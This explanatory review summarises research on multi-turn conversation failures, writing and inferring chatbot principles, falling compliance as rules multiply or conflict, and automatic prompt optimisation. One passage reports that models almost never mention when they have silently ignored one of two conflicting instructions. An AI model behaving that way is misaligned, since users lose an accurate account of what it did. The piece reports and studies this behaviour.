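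Switching tasks was harder because the model had to drop some of the old request while keeping the parts that still applied. For example, a traveller who goes from choosing a restaurant to booking it still wants the same city and date. In the arithmetic conversations, Tack and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to state what the user currently wanted. It was right 96% of the time after the user had revised two details, but only 82% of the time after the user had switched tasks twice.

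Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that these failures happen because the model misreads what the user wants, not because it lacks ability. An experiment by Chen and colleagues supports this. They gave one copy of a model the current task in a single message and gave another copy the whole conversation. The two copies had the same skills, but the first had a clearer statement of the task. The researchers then trained the second copy to bring its token probabilities closer to the first's. Averaged over four open-weight models and all four conditions, accuracy on the conversations rose from 40.3% to 51.1%.

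When a change had been rejected, performance rose from 31.5% to 38.6%. This gain was no better than that from ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers, so rejected ideas remained a problem.

### The effect of the old text

Cancelled text can influence a model partly because models tend to copy what is in their context. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured this in agents, systems in which a model acts by calling software tools. When a call fails, the software usually adds the call and the error message to the context to help the model avoid the mistake. Gumaan tested six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion weights, and found that adding them made the models more likely to repeat the failed call.

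To find out whether the copied call or the error message was responsible, Gumaan compared the probability of writing the failed call in three situations: before the attempt (*p*₀), after the call with a neutral reply such as "call recorded" (*p*₁), and after the call with its error message (*p*₂). The total change then splits into two parts:

log *p*₂ − log *p*₀ = (log *p*₁ − log *p*₀) + (log *p*₂ − log *p*₁)

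The first bracket is the effect of having the call in the context, and the second is the effect of learning that it failed. The copied text accounted for 83% of the increase. The error message slightly raised the chance of repetition with tool calls and slightly lowered it when the models were repairing programs. When the models were given four candidate calls, their probability of choosing the failed one rose from 6% to 54%.

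An instruction not to repeat failed calls had no measurable effect on this probability. Replacing the call with a short description of the failure removed 76% of the increase. An error message that quoted the call made repetition more likely, which suggests that users of small models should describe a mistake instead of pasting the bad passage back in. Larger models may not need this precaution, because the effect weakened with size within each model family, but Gumaan did not test the much larger models behind current chatbots.

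A conversation can also change how a model internally represents the topic being discussed. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026), the researchers trained a simple classifier on the activations of Google's Gemma 3 27B. The classifier learned to tell true from false answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. The researchers then replayed a scripted conversation in which the model makes increasingly strange claims about chakras and finally describes itself as a god.

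For each question, they subtracted the classifier's score for the false answer from its score for the true one, then added up the differences. The total was positive at the start. By the end it was negative for questions about chakras, meaning that the classifier now scored the false answers higher overall, while the total for general science questions changed much less. The model's accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 77.8% to zero.

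The researchers then added another exchange in which the user asks the model to review the conversation for problems and the model criticises its earlier replies. The total moved substantially back towards the true answers but did not fully recover. This was a single, extreme conversation, so it doesn't show how well an ordinary correction works. In a scripted argument between two models, the representations also switched back and forth with each speaker. Lampinen and colleagues therefore suggested that the model was adapting to a role and had not changed its underlying knowledge.

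### Correct, edit, rewind or restart

When an old mistake returns, the user has four main choices, which differ in how much of the earlier text stays in the model's context.

| Choice | What the model reads next |
|---|---|
| Add a correction | The whole conversation, followed by the correction |
| Edit an earlier message | The conversation up to that message, in its new wording |
| Rewind | The conversation up to a point before the mistake, followed by a new message |
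| Restart with a full restatement | One message with everything that still applies |

**Adding a correction** is the easiest choice, and a reasonable one in short conversations, where revisions do little harm. It may work better if the user also repeats the rest of the request. When Tack and colleagues had software restate the full current request at every turn, GPT-5.5's accuracy on database queries after two task switches rose from 65% to 75%, still short of the 80% it reached when given the request in a single message. GPT-4o's score rose from 59.1% to 65.3% when Laban and colleagues repeated all the earlier details in each new message.

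**Editing** the original message removes the old requirement, so the model has only one version to follow. Intent-Eval's single-message results are the closest test of editing a first message. Models scored almost six points higher when the message gave the new number from the start than when it gave the old number and then changed it. Editing a message further back also removes the replies that followed, which may repeat the old requirement.

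Rewinding a conversation can help if the user picks the right place to return to. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) replayed finished conversations with the same user messages but altered the model's earlier replies. Replacing every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged" raised the average score by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a smaller comparison, padding the replacements to the length of the original replies made almost no difference, so any benefit came from removing the content rather than shortening the context.

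Li and colleagues then took 237 conversations that had gone worse than the single-message version, replaced one reply at a time, and had the model regenerate the later replies. In 63.7% of these conversations, at least one replacement improved the result, though most replacements changed nothing. This figure probably overstates the benefit, because they picked conversations that had gone badly and tried several replacements in each, so some would have improved by chance. A user who rewinds a conversation will usually have to guess which reply to remove.

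**Restarting with a full restatement** has the strongest support. Laban and colleagues found that GPT-4o scored 90.9% when it got all the details of a task in one new message, and 76.6% when it got the same details in a final message at the end of a conversation that had spread them out. The old conversation therefore accounts for most or all of the difference. GPT-4o-mini scored 84.4% and 66.5%. Both models are old, and the difference may be smaller for current ones, since GPT-5.5 came within five points of its single-message score when software restated the request.

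Laban and colleagues recommend asking the model to consolidate everything the user has said into a summary, then starting a new conversation with it. The user should read the summary before using it, especially after a change of task, because it may contain requirements that no longer apply.

The restatement also has to include the correction. Gumaan tested one very small model on 24 tasks and found that deleting each failed call from its context raised the share of failed actions that repeated an earlier failure from 31% to 80%. The model ran without randomness, so the same context led to the same mistake. Chat products usually add some randomness, but a request that caused a misunderstanding once may well do so again if the user resends it unchanged.

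### Finding the turn that went wrong

Starting again is wasteful when only one part of a long conversation went wrong. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) describes a method called Loci for finding that part. In the paper's example, a user looking for a flight says "Not before 6 p.m.", but the assistant mistakenly records and searches for flights before 6 p.m. The user rejects the flight it offers, which shows that something is wrong but not which recorded requirement is at fault.

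Loci takes each remaining flight and works out which requirements would have to be mistaken if that were the flight the user wanted. It then gives each requirement *i* a score:

*c*ᵢ = sum of *b*(*x*) over every flight *x* that requirement *i* rules out

Here *b*(*x*) is the estimated probability that the user wants flight *x*. In the simplest version, all flights start with equal weight. Loci multiplies a flight's weight by ρ for each recorded requirement the flight meets and by 1 − ρ for each one it breaks, where ρ is the assumed chance that the assistant recorded a requirement correctly. Loci then scales the weights to add up to 1.

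Suppose the assistant has also recorded that the flight must be direct and cost under $500, and that the user has rejected the only flight meeting all three requirements. Four flights remain. Two break only the time requirement, one breaks only the price requirement, and one breaks both the time and direct-flight requirements. With ρ = 0.9, each of the first three has a weight of 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081, and the fourth has a weight of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009. After scaling, the scores are 0.68 for the time, 0.32 for the price and 0.04 for the direct flight, so the time is the most likely mistake.

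If the score is high, Loci removes the requirement without asking. If the score is moderate, Loci asks the user to confirm the requirement. If the score is low, Loci leaves everything in place and continues.

Morosini and colleagues counted the extra questions, checks and wrong guesses needed to recover from a failure. They used a set of dialogues about tasks such as finding a hotel, and a guessing game played by Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024.

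| Method | Guessing game | Task dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| Start again from nothing | 41.8 | 3.17 |
| Check the latest requirement first | 20.2 | 3.54 |
| Loci | 8.1 | 2.63 |

Restarting did badly in the game because the assistant discarded everything it had learned and had to ask for it again. Restarting did much less harm in the dialogues, where the assistant could recover each requirement with one direct question. Neither result is evidence against restarting with a full restatement, which keeps the information.

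Asking a model to find its own mistake may not work well. In the guessing game, Loci needed 41% fewer steps than a version in which Llama ranked its earlier interpretations by how likely they were to be wrong. A stronger model might do better. But Loci needs a list of everything the user might want, and it assumes that the user's wishes stay the same, so it would treat a traveller's change of mind as a misunderstanding by the assistant.

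Users can check by hand, without the probabilities. The traveller could ask VacationBot to list the requirements it is working from. If the list still has the flight landing in Tokyo, the traveller could correct that line and paste the list into a new conversation.

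## Turning criticisms into written principles

A corrected list of requirements helps with only one trip. To improve the plans VacationBot gives everyone, its developer has to turn complaints about particular replies into principles. This takes judgement, because one complaint can lead to several rules. For example, "This ignores my interests" could become a rule to ask about interests, to infer them from earlier messages, or to offer several plans for different tastes.

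Before finishing their tool, Petridis and colleagues watched eight designers and engineers write principles for chatbots of their own choosing. The participants struggled to work out what they disliked about a reply and to phrase a rule that would prevent it. They also found it hard to imagine a better version of a passable reply. Rules generally worked better when they specified both what the chatbot should do and when. For example, the complaint that a bot didn't introduce itself works better as an instruction to introduce itself at the start of the conversation and explain what it can help with.

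### How ConstitutionMaker works

ConstitutionMaker divides the work between the user and a language model.

1. The user names the chatbot, describes its purpose and starts a conversation with it.
2. At each turn, the tool shows three candidate replies, so the user can compare them.
3. The user picks a reply and praises it (which the tool calls "kudos"), criticises it or rewrites it.
4. After praise or criticism, the model suggests three reasons why the reply is good or bad. The user selects one or types their own.
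5. The model turns that reason into a principle, using the conversation so far to decide when the rule should apply.
6. The tool adds the principle to the chatbot's prompt, along with the description of the bot and the conversation. The user can edit the principle, or rewind the conversation to see whether the bot now follows it.

In one session, a participant asked FoodBot, a meal-planning assistant, which of several pizzerias had the best thin crust. The bot named one, and he disliked the answer but couldn't explain why until he saw a suggested reason, which was that the reply gave no information about the other pizzerias. The tool then wrote a rule telling the bot to cover every item in a list when a user asks about an attribute of them, and the new replies compared all the crusts. He wanted this comparison, but another user who asks for the best pizzeria may just want a name.

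### Kinds of principle

Petridis and colleagues collected 79 principles from their early sessions and sorted them by when they apply. An unconditional principle applies to every reply and may set a personality ("Act grumpy all the time"), limit the bot to certain subjects or specify the form of its answers. A conditional principle applies only in certain circumstances.

| What the principle depends on | Example |
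|---|---|
| Nothing (unconditional) | Keep replies to 20 words |
| The whole conversation | Write an itinerary once the user has given all the necessary information |
| The user's latest message | If the user mentions last night's cuisine, recommend a different one |
| What the bot is about to do | When listing suggestions, write them as ordinary text, not bullet points |

Some conditional principles also take several turns to carry out. A bot can ask for the user's location in one message. But one rule for a role-playing game was that players should meet small obstacles and not succeed on their first attempt, and to follow it the bot has to remember what has already happened.

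A conditional rule gives the model more ways to fail. It can misjudge whether the condition holds, or judge correctly and still fail to apply the rule. Rules that depend on the whole conversation are probably the least reliable, since models often lose track of details that users reveal over several messages.

### What the user study measured

Petridis and colleagues tested ConstitutionMaker with 14 professionals at a large technology company, all of whom had written prompts before. Each participant spent 20 minutes with it and 20 minutes with a simpler version, writing principles for VacationBot with one and FoodBot with the other. The simpler version showed one reply at a time and left participants to write the principles themselves. Participants then rated both versions from 1 to 7.

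| Measure | ConstitutionMaker | Simpler version |
|---|---|---|
| Principles written per chatbot | 6.78 | 4.42 |
| "My rules can guide the bot effectively" | 5.79 | 4.00 |
| "It was easy to turn my feedback into rules" | 5.86 | 3.93 |
| "I could write rules quickly" | 5.86 | 3.64 |
| "I had to work hard mentally" | 3.00 | 5.21 |

(The statements are shortened.) All of these differences were statistically significant, and 12 of the 14 participants preferred ConstitutionMaker. Participants did not feel that it gave them significantly more varied ideas for rules.

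Participants wrote 95 principles with ConstitutionMaker. Of these, 40 began as praise, 28 as criticism and 13 as rewrites, and participants typed the other 14 by hand. When they praised a reply, they accepted a suggested reason 37 times out of 40, but when they criticised one, they wrote their own reason 20 times out of 28. Perhaps people have a more specific reason in mind when they criticise a reply than when they praise one.

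Praise also led participants to write rules they would have missed through criticism alone. With the simpler version, they mostly wrote rules when the bot did something clearly wrong. One participant, who was planning a trip with young children, compared three replies and noticed that only one mentioned which hikes near Denali suited children. She turned this into a rule about using information the user had already given. If she had seen only one of the other two replies, she might have accepted it without writing a rule.

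The study measured how participants felt about their principles, not how often the chatbots followed them, so it can't show that the principles worked better. The larger number of principles isn't a benefit in itself either, especially as the researchers had encouraged everyone to write at least ten. Petridis and colleagues acknowledge that well-written principles are often not enough to steer a model robustly, and that a model may "forget" older ones as the list grows.

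### Vague, narrow and contradictory rules

One participant in the study, using the simpler version, told FoodBot to "be cognizant of the user's dietary preferences". He wanted the bot to ask about preferences and allergies before suggesting a meal plan, but he didn't say in the rule that it should ask, or when. Rules like this often didn't change the replies.

A rule can also be too specific. VacationBot had been asking one participant sensible questions before suggesting destinations, without any rule telling it to. He praised a reply for asking about his budget, and ConstitutionMaker wrote the rule "Ask the user their budget before providing vacation options". From then on the bot asked only about budget. The participant had liked that the bot was gathering information, but the rule covered only one example of this. A rule telling the bot to ask for whichever of budget, dates and interests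 the user hadn't given might have avoided this.

Another participant, using the simpler version, asked VacationBot for dog-friendly hotels and got three suggestions. He wanted more, so he added a rule to provide at least ten recommendations. Later he asked which of several options the bot recommended, got a list of their merits, and added a rule to give only one recommendation. VacationBot then alternated between the two rules. Both complaints were reasonable, but he wrote each rule in response to a single reply and didn't say which situation it applied to.

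Another participant suggested going through a whole conversation as a user before writing any rules, which would make it easier to notice that people want different things at different stages. Others doubted that written rules were the best tool for everything. They suggested a slider for reply length and a sample reply to show the format.

### Wording a principle

Guides to prompting often advise telling a model what to do instead of what to avoid. Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found some support for this in *C3AI*, though the effect was small. They collected 185 principles from AI research, public consultation and psychology, along with 1,800 conversations in which people had preferred one of two replies. A small model, Llama-3-8B, then chose between the same replies, following one principle at a time. Its choices matched the human ones 57.8% of the time on average, compared with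 50% for guessing.

Positively worded principles, such as "choose the response that is most reliable", matched human choices more often than negatively worded ones, with an odds ratio of 1.27. Kyrychenko and colleagues describe this as 27% more likely, but the 27% applies to the odds, which are the probability of a match divided by the probability of no match. If a negative principle matches 55% of the time, its odds are 0.55 / 0.45 = 1.22. Multiplying by 1.27 gives odds of 1.55, which is a probability of 1.55 / 2.55, or about 61%, a gain of roughly six percentage points. Principles about behaviour ("provide a reliable response") also did better than principles about character ("be a reliable assistant"), but only by about one point.

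The pattern was different when the researchers fine-tuned models on a set of principles. Another copy of Llama-3-8B judged whether each trained model's replies followed a given principle better than the original model's. One trained model won 62.7% of these comparisons on avoiding aggression and 62.0% on being cautious with medical advice, but only 25.7% on being friendly. The difference may be due mostly to the training conversations, which were all about avoiding harm, rather than to the wording of the principles.

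Neither experiment put a principle into a chatbot's prompt and counted how often the bot obeyed it, so it remains open whether "keep replies under 100 words" works better than "don't write long replies". The first version also gives a number, which makes it easier to follow and check.

How detailed the principles should be depends on their purpose. Kyrychenko and colleagues cite a finding by Kundu and colleagues that training on a few general principles about the good of humanity made models relatively harmless, while specific principles gave finer control over behaviour. Someone correcting a chatbot usually wants that finer control. But a longer list is not always better. Kyrychenko and colleagues cut a 58-principle constitution to 15 by removing overlapping and unstable principles. The model they trained on the shorter list resisted 67.9% of attempts to talk it into misbehaving, compared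 with 58.0% for the model trained on the full list. It did about as well on other tests, which suggests that many of the original principles were redundant.

### Inferring principles from choices and edits

People sometimes know which reply they prefer but not why. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, developed a method for working out the rules behind a set of such choices. It looks for a constitution *c*, of at most *n* principles, that solves this problem:

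maximise agreement(*p*ₒ, *p*ₘ(*c*)), subject to |*c*| ≤ *n*

Here *p*ₒ is the set of original choices, *p*ₘ(*c*) is the set of choices a language model makes when it follows *c*, and agreement is the percentage of choices that match.

The method first shows a model each pair of replies and asks for principles that could explain why one was chosen over the other. This produces many near-duplicates, so software groups the principles by meaning and keeps one at random from each group. The model then applies every remaining principle to every pair, voting for one of the replies or marking the principle as irrelevant. The software discards principles that don't help predict the choices or are relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs, and ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes.

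Suppose a traveller has made 100 choices. "Prefer the shorter plan" is relevant to 60 of them and correct for 45, so it scores 45 − 15 = 30. "Prefer plans with temples" is correct every time but relevant to only six choices, so the software drops it. This removes rules that fit a few choices by accident, but it can also remove a preference that rarely comes up and matters a great deal when it does.

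Findeis and colleagues first tested the method on made-up preferences, such as cats over dogs and lemon over raspberry ice cream. From only 30 choices, it often produced principles close to the real ones. For a harder test, they reversed choices made by human annotators, so that the correct principles went against what models usually prefer. With principles extracted from 65 choices, GPT-4o agreed with 66% of a separate set of reversed choices, compared with 27% without them. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same principles. Both models are old, but the comparison shows that a principle can be right and still fail because the model has trouble acting against its usual preferences.

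A principle that predicts someone's choices may not be one they would endorse. Findeis and colleagues point to evidence that annotators sometimes prefer assertive answers to truthful ones, and a method that reproduces their choices accurately would learn that preference too. Different constitutions may also explain the same choices about equally well. Anyone using the method to customise a chatbot should therefore read the principles before adding them to the prompt.

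An edit gives more information than a choice, because it shows the text the user wanted. ConstitutionMaker's rewrite option has the model describe how the edited reply differs from the original and then write a principle from that description. Petridis and colleagues found that asking for the description first led to better principles. But an edit doesn't show why the user made it. A traveller who cuts a plan from seven days to five may want a slower trip, a shorter message or a flight home on Friday, so the inferred rule still needs checking. Participants also found rewriting cumbersome, which is probably why it produced so few of the principles.

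### How many rules a prompt can carry

Each new complaint tends to add a rule, and with more rules, a reply is more likely to break at least one. If a model follows each of ten rules 95% of the time, and its failures are independent, about 60% of its replies (0.95¹⁰) will follow all ten. To follow all ten in 95% of replies, it would have to follow each rule about 99.5% of the time.

| Number of rules | Chance of following all of them, at 95% each | At 99% each |
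|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% |
| 5 | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% |
| 50 | 8% | 61% |

Real rules vary in difficulty, so the calculation multiplies a different success rate for each. According to *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), when GPT-4o was given one instruction at a time, it avoided forbidden keywords 95% of the time, followed an instruction about bullet points 88% of the time and wrote the required number of sentences 73% of the time. Multiplying these rates (0.95 × 0.88 × 0.73) gives an estimated 61% chance of following all three rules together.

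This arithmetic assumes that failures are independent and that adding rules doesn't make each one harder to follow. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested both assumptions with 15 models and up to 12 rules at a time, using software to check every rule. Failures were fairly independent, with an average correlation of only 0.067 between failures on two rules. The strongest correlations were between rules that depend on the same feature of the text. For example, a reply with the wrong number of sentences breaks every rule about sentences.

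But each rule did become harder to follow as others joined it. Averaged over all the models, the chance of following any one of *k* rules was close to

72.0% × 0.922^(*k* − 1)

With eight rules, this gives about 41% for each rule. Models followed all eight in 5.7% of cases. If every model followed each rule independently 41% of the time, all eight would be followed in less than 0.1% of cases, but the average combines strong and weak models, and the strong ones probably account for most of the complete successes. GPT-5.5 did best, and its rate of complete success fell below half only at seven rules. For 12 of the 15 models, the rate fell below half at three rules or fewer.

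Those limits are pessimistic for ordinary chatbots, because many of the rules were closer to word puzzles, such as avoiding a common letter or writing a sentence that gives its own word count. Models followed easier rules much more often. Across the whole test, they avoided a forbidden word about 90% of the time but wrote the required number of paragraphs only 40% of the time. As the list of rules grew, compliance fell most for rules that a model has to track throughout a reply.

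In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) tested longer lists of simpler rules. Models had to write a short essay with a specified opening word, closing sentence, number of paragraphs and length range, and no exclamation marks. The other rules required or banned particular words. The table shows how often a reply met every rule.

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
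| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

If failures were independent, Claude Sonnet 5's results would mean it followed each rule about 99.4% of the time with ten rules and 96.5% with forty. This small drop has a large effect when the model must follow all forty rules at once.

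Models do far better when each instruction is to include a single word. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* introduced IFScale, a 2025 test that asks for a business report containing up to 500 given words. The best of 20 models included 68% of the words when there were 500. This test is the source of a common belief that models can handle only 150 to 200 instructions. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* reports a rerun with 2026 models, in which new models could include all 500 words. GPT-5.5 included about 99% of the words when there were 5,000.

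Arize, a company that sells monitoring software for AI systems, concludes that prompts can now be extremely detailed. The test gives only limited support for this. It measures the share of words included, so a report that scores 99% could still be missing 50 of the 5,000. A model also needs to include each word only once, whereas a rule about tone or length applies to the whole reply. Eliav's essays had a length limit too, which probably explains part of the difference.

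Long prompts in real products seem closer to the harder tests. *AgentIF*, one of the studies reviewed in *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026), took instructions from real agent applications, and even the best model fully followed fewer than 30% of them. *SEQUOR*, also reviewed there, tested rules from real conversations over 50 turns. Between the first turn and the last, accuracy fell by more than 11% with a single rule and by more than 38% with several. The access–compliance gap seems to widen as a conversation goes on.

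### Getting more rules followed

Layout makes little difference for most models. Eliav compared rules written as a formatted list, plain text, prose and a table, and found no format that was reliably best. However, Gemini 3.5 Flash did much worse with prose and tables once there were 40 rules. With 160 rules, moving them from the system prompt to the user's message helped two models, hurt two and made no clear difference to the fifth.

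Vasileva found that asking a model to plan before writing didn't help. Having it check and revise its answer, or generating five answers and keeping any that obeyed every rule, allowed it to handle only one or two more rules. Selecting from five answers also requires a program that can identify a good one. In *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025) report gains of up to seven points with two instructions and four points with ten from correcting replies after the model has written them. Repeating the rules at the end of the prompt may help more. In a 2026 experiment by Mittal, which Kutomanov describes, this often restored compliance with formatting rules to between 90% and 100% when a difficult task had lowered it.

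The simplest remedy is to have fewer rules. A developer can delete rules that no longer change the bot's behaviour, merge those that overlap, and move anything a program can check, such as a word limit, from the prompt into code. Software can also search for a shorter or better-worded prompt.

### When rules conflict

Lists also fail because their rules clash. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (Anand and Chattaraj, 2026) reports that three models followed about 96% of instructions when given one at a time. With 20 at a time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed 60%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 43% and GPT-5-mini 20%. In one example with eight instructions, GPT-5-mini was told to answer in JSON, a strict data format for programs to read. It did so, but without warning it broke four other instructions, including ones for a section heading and a closing summary line, because valid JSON could not include them.

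Anand and Chattaraj blame conflicts for the decline, whereas Vasileva found that failures were nearly independent. The difference comes mostly from how they chose the rules. Vasileva's software rejected combinations that no reply could satisfy, while Anand and Chattaraj combined instructions at random. Of their 231 pairs, 15 were logically impossible, and about 12% of the others failed together more often than expected. So the multiplication rule is a reasonable guide for compatible rules, and conflicts reduce compliance further. Rules that come from separate complaints, as VacationBot's did, are more like the random combinations, since nobody has checked that they are compatible.

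When two rules conflict, their order can decide which one a model follows. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, gave 14 open-weight models pairs of instructions that no reply could satisfy together, such as two different ways of capitalising a name. With both instructions in the same message, when a model followed either one, it followed the earlier one 72% to 95% of the time, depending on the model. With the instructions in separate messages, that share fell to between 23% and 63%.

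A developer who adds corrections to the end of a list might expect the newest rule to replace an older one, but these models would usually follow the older rule. Correcting a rule should therefore mean editing or deleting it. Laddha and colleagues didn't test the largest commercial models, which may behave differently.

The content of the rules also matters. Vasileva gave models pairs of rules that couldn't both be satisfied, such as avoiding the letter "e" and including the word "telephone". The models included the word 73% of the time and never avoided the letter. When one rule banned digits and another called for numbers with a certain total, they obeyed the ban 91% of the time. A rule's position had almost no effect on compliance in her main tests, but those rules were compatible, so the models didn't have to choose between them.

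A principle in the system prompt can also conflict with what a user asks for. Developers often intend the system prompt to take precedence, and in *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) found that it did in 84.6% of such conflicts on average across 32 model configurations. But results have varied widely between models. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reports that, of eight models tested, some favoured the system prompt, some favoured the user, and for others it made no difference where the instruction came from. Laddha and colleagues found that Qwen models usually followed a later message over an instruction at the start of the system prompt, while OpenAI's gpt-oss models more often kept to the original instruction. A traveller who tells VacationBot to skip the questions may therefore get an itinerary from one model and a question about interests from another.

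Models rarely point out that two instructions conflict. In tests by Laddha and colleagues, at most 2.9% of the replies that followed one instruction over the other mentioned the conflict or hedged. The user sees a normal reply and has no reason to suspect that the model ignored a rule.

One way to handle conflicting rules is to state which takes priority. Anand and Chattaraj had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite each list of instructions, grouping related ones and adding a note about priority wherever two conflicted. With 8 to 20 instructions, this raised compliance by 11.0 points for GPT-5-mini and 3.3 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but made no reliable difference for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Laddha and colleagues tried numbering instructions by priority. Qwen3.5-9B followed the ranking in 72.5% of replies, or 91.2% when it could reason before answering. No model they tested reached 95%, even with only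 two levels of priority.

Removing the conflict is safer, but someone has to find it first. Petridis and colleagues suggested having a model compare the principles two at a time. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026) tested a similar method on rules for a coding assistant. The researchers wrote new rules to contradict existing ones and asked two models to identify the conflicts. One model found nine out of eleven and the other found five. Both missed a real conflict, between a new rule about preserving data types and an older one about invalid input, in all five attempts. Rerunning a saved example exposed it immediately, because code that had returned 29.75 now stopped with an error.

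VacationBot's conflict is easier to spot and fix, because the two rules were meant for different situations. A single rule could have the bot offer at least ten places when the traveller wants options, and one when the traveller asks which to choose.

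## Letting a model rewrite the prompt from feedback

Two conflicting rules are easy to merge by hand, but with dozens of rules and hundreds of complaints, it is tempting to give the job to a language model. In automatic prompt optimisation, a model reads the prompt and the failures and drafts a new prompt, and software checks whether the draft does better.

### The basic loop

Most of these methods are variations on one procedure. The developer starts with a prompt, a set of examples and a way to score the outputs. They divide the examples into three groups: one for finding faults, one for judging edits (the validation set) and one for a final test.

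1. Run the current prompt on a few examples from the first group.
2. Score the outputs and collect written criticism of the failures, which may come from a person, a model or an automatic error message.
3. Give an editor model the prompt, the failures and the criticism, and ask for a revised prompt.
4. Run the revised prompt on the validation set.
5. Keep the revision if it scores higher than the old prompt, and otherwise discard it.
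6. Repeat until the budget runs out, then measure the final prompt on the test group.

In symbols, the loop searches for the prompt *p* that solves this problem:

maximise the average of μ(*M*(*x*; *p*), *y*), using at most *B* runs

Here *M*(*x*; *p*) is the model's output for input *x* under prompt *p*, *y* is any information needed for scoring, such as the right answer, and μ is the score. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a typical set-up that uses half of its 100 to 300 examples to find failures and the other half to choose revisions, and runs for at most three rounds.

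An experiment in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (Rong He, 2026) shows a single edit from start to finish. Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, answered reasoning questions using a short list of instructions. Rong He had planted a bad rule in the list, telling the model to round arithmetic results to the nearest ten. This cut its arithmetic accuracy from 80% to 27%.

The model answered −40 to a problem whose correct answer was −37. A copy of the same model, acting as editor, received the instructions, the problem, the reply and the correct answer. It criticised the assistant for applying the rounding rule when nothing in the problem required rounding, but did not criticise the rule itself. It then limited the rule to problems that explicitly require a rounded result. With the revised instructions, the model solved this problem and at least half of the others it had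 got wrong because of the rule.

### Editing one principle at a time

A model that rewrites a whole prompt can damage parts that were working. *Constitutional Experts* (Petridis, Wedin and colleagues, 2024) limits the model to adding, deleting or revising one principle per edit, which also lets a person see what changed.

The method was tested on classification tasks, such as deciding whether a comment is hateful. Software first sorts the training examples by meaning into two or three clusters, and each cluster gets its own prompt, called an expert. In each of five rounds, a stronger model explains up to three wrong answers and suggests two edits for each. The software then scores the edited prompts and keeps the best three. When the system is in use, each new input goes to the expert whose cluster it most resembles.

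One prompt began with little more than the statement that a comment is hateful. Over five rounds, the editor added principles about threats of violence and hate speech aimed at individuals. It then narrowed the first statement to hatred of a group for characteristics such as race or religion. The prompt's F1 score, which combines the share of hateful comments it catches with the share of flagged comments that are actually hateful, rose from 0.79 to 0.85.

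Across six tasks, F1 was on average 10.9% higher than with the better of two earlier methods. This is a relative gain, equal to about 0.06 on F1's scale from 0 to 1. More than half of the 10.9% came from one task, spotting offensive messages in conversations. Routing inputs to different experts accounted for only about 2%. These 2024 results are from Google's PaLM 2 models and cover only yes-or-no classification.

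Petridis, Wedin and colleagues warn that because each edit responds to a single example, it may make a principle too specific or remove a useful part. VacationBot's rule about asking only for a budget had the same problem, even though a person had approved it.

### GEPA and reinforcement learning

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) changed the loop in two ways. First, besides a score, the editor reads the record of each run, including the model's reasoning and tool calls, and text from the scorer, such as a compiler error or a list of unmet requirements. This text can also include human graders' written explanations, so users' complaints could be used this way.

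Second, GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto) does not always edit the prompt with the best average. It keeps a pool of prompts and looks at which one does best on each validation example. Suppose three versions of VacationBot's prompt have these scores on four conversations:

| Prompt | Family trip | City break | Hiking trip | Business trip | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.70 |
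| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.50 |

A method that always edits the best prompt would choose A every time and lose whatever B contained about hiking. GEPA drops C, which leads on no conversation, and picks A with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4, in proportion to the number of conversations each one leads. It runs the chosen prompt on three training examples, has the editor revise it, and runs the revision on the same three. Only revisions that score higher on those examples are run on the full validation set and added to the pool. On four tasks, this way of choosing raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always editing the best prompt.

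The main comparison was with GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning, which changes the weights. Both methods started from Qwen3 8B.

| Task | Original prompt | GRPO | GEPA | Runs used by GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions needing several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (checking claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
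| PUPA (hiding private details) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |

GRPO used 24,000 runs on every task and outperformed GEPA only on AIME. GEPA used most of its runs for validation rather than for producing criticism. Optimising prompts for all six tasks with GPT-4.1 mini cost $86. Prompts written for Qwen3 8B also raised GPT-4.1 mini's average by 9 points without further changes.

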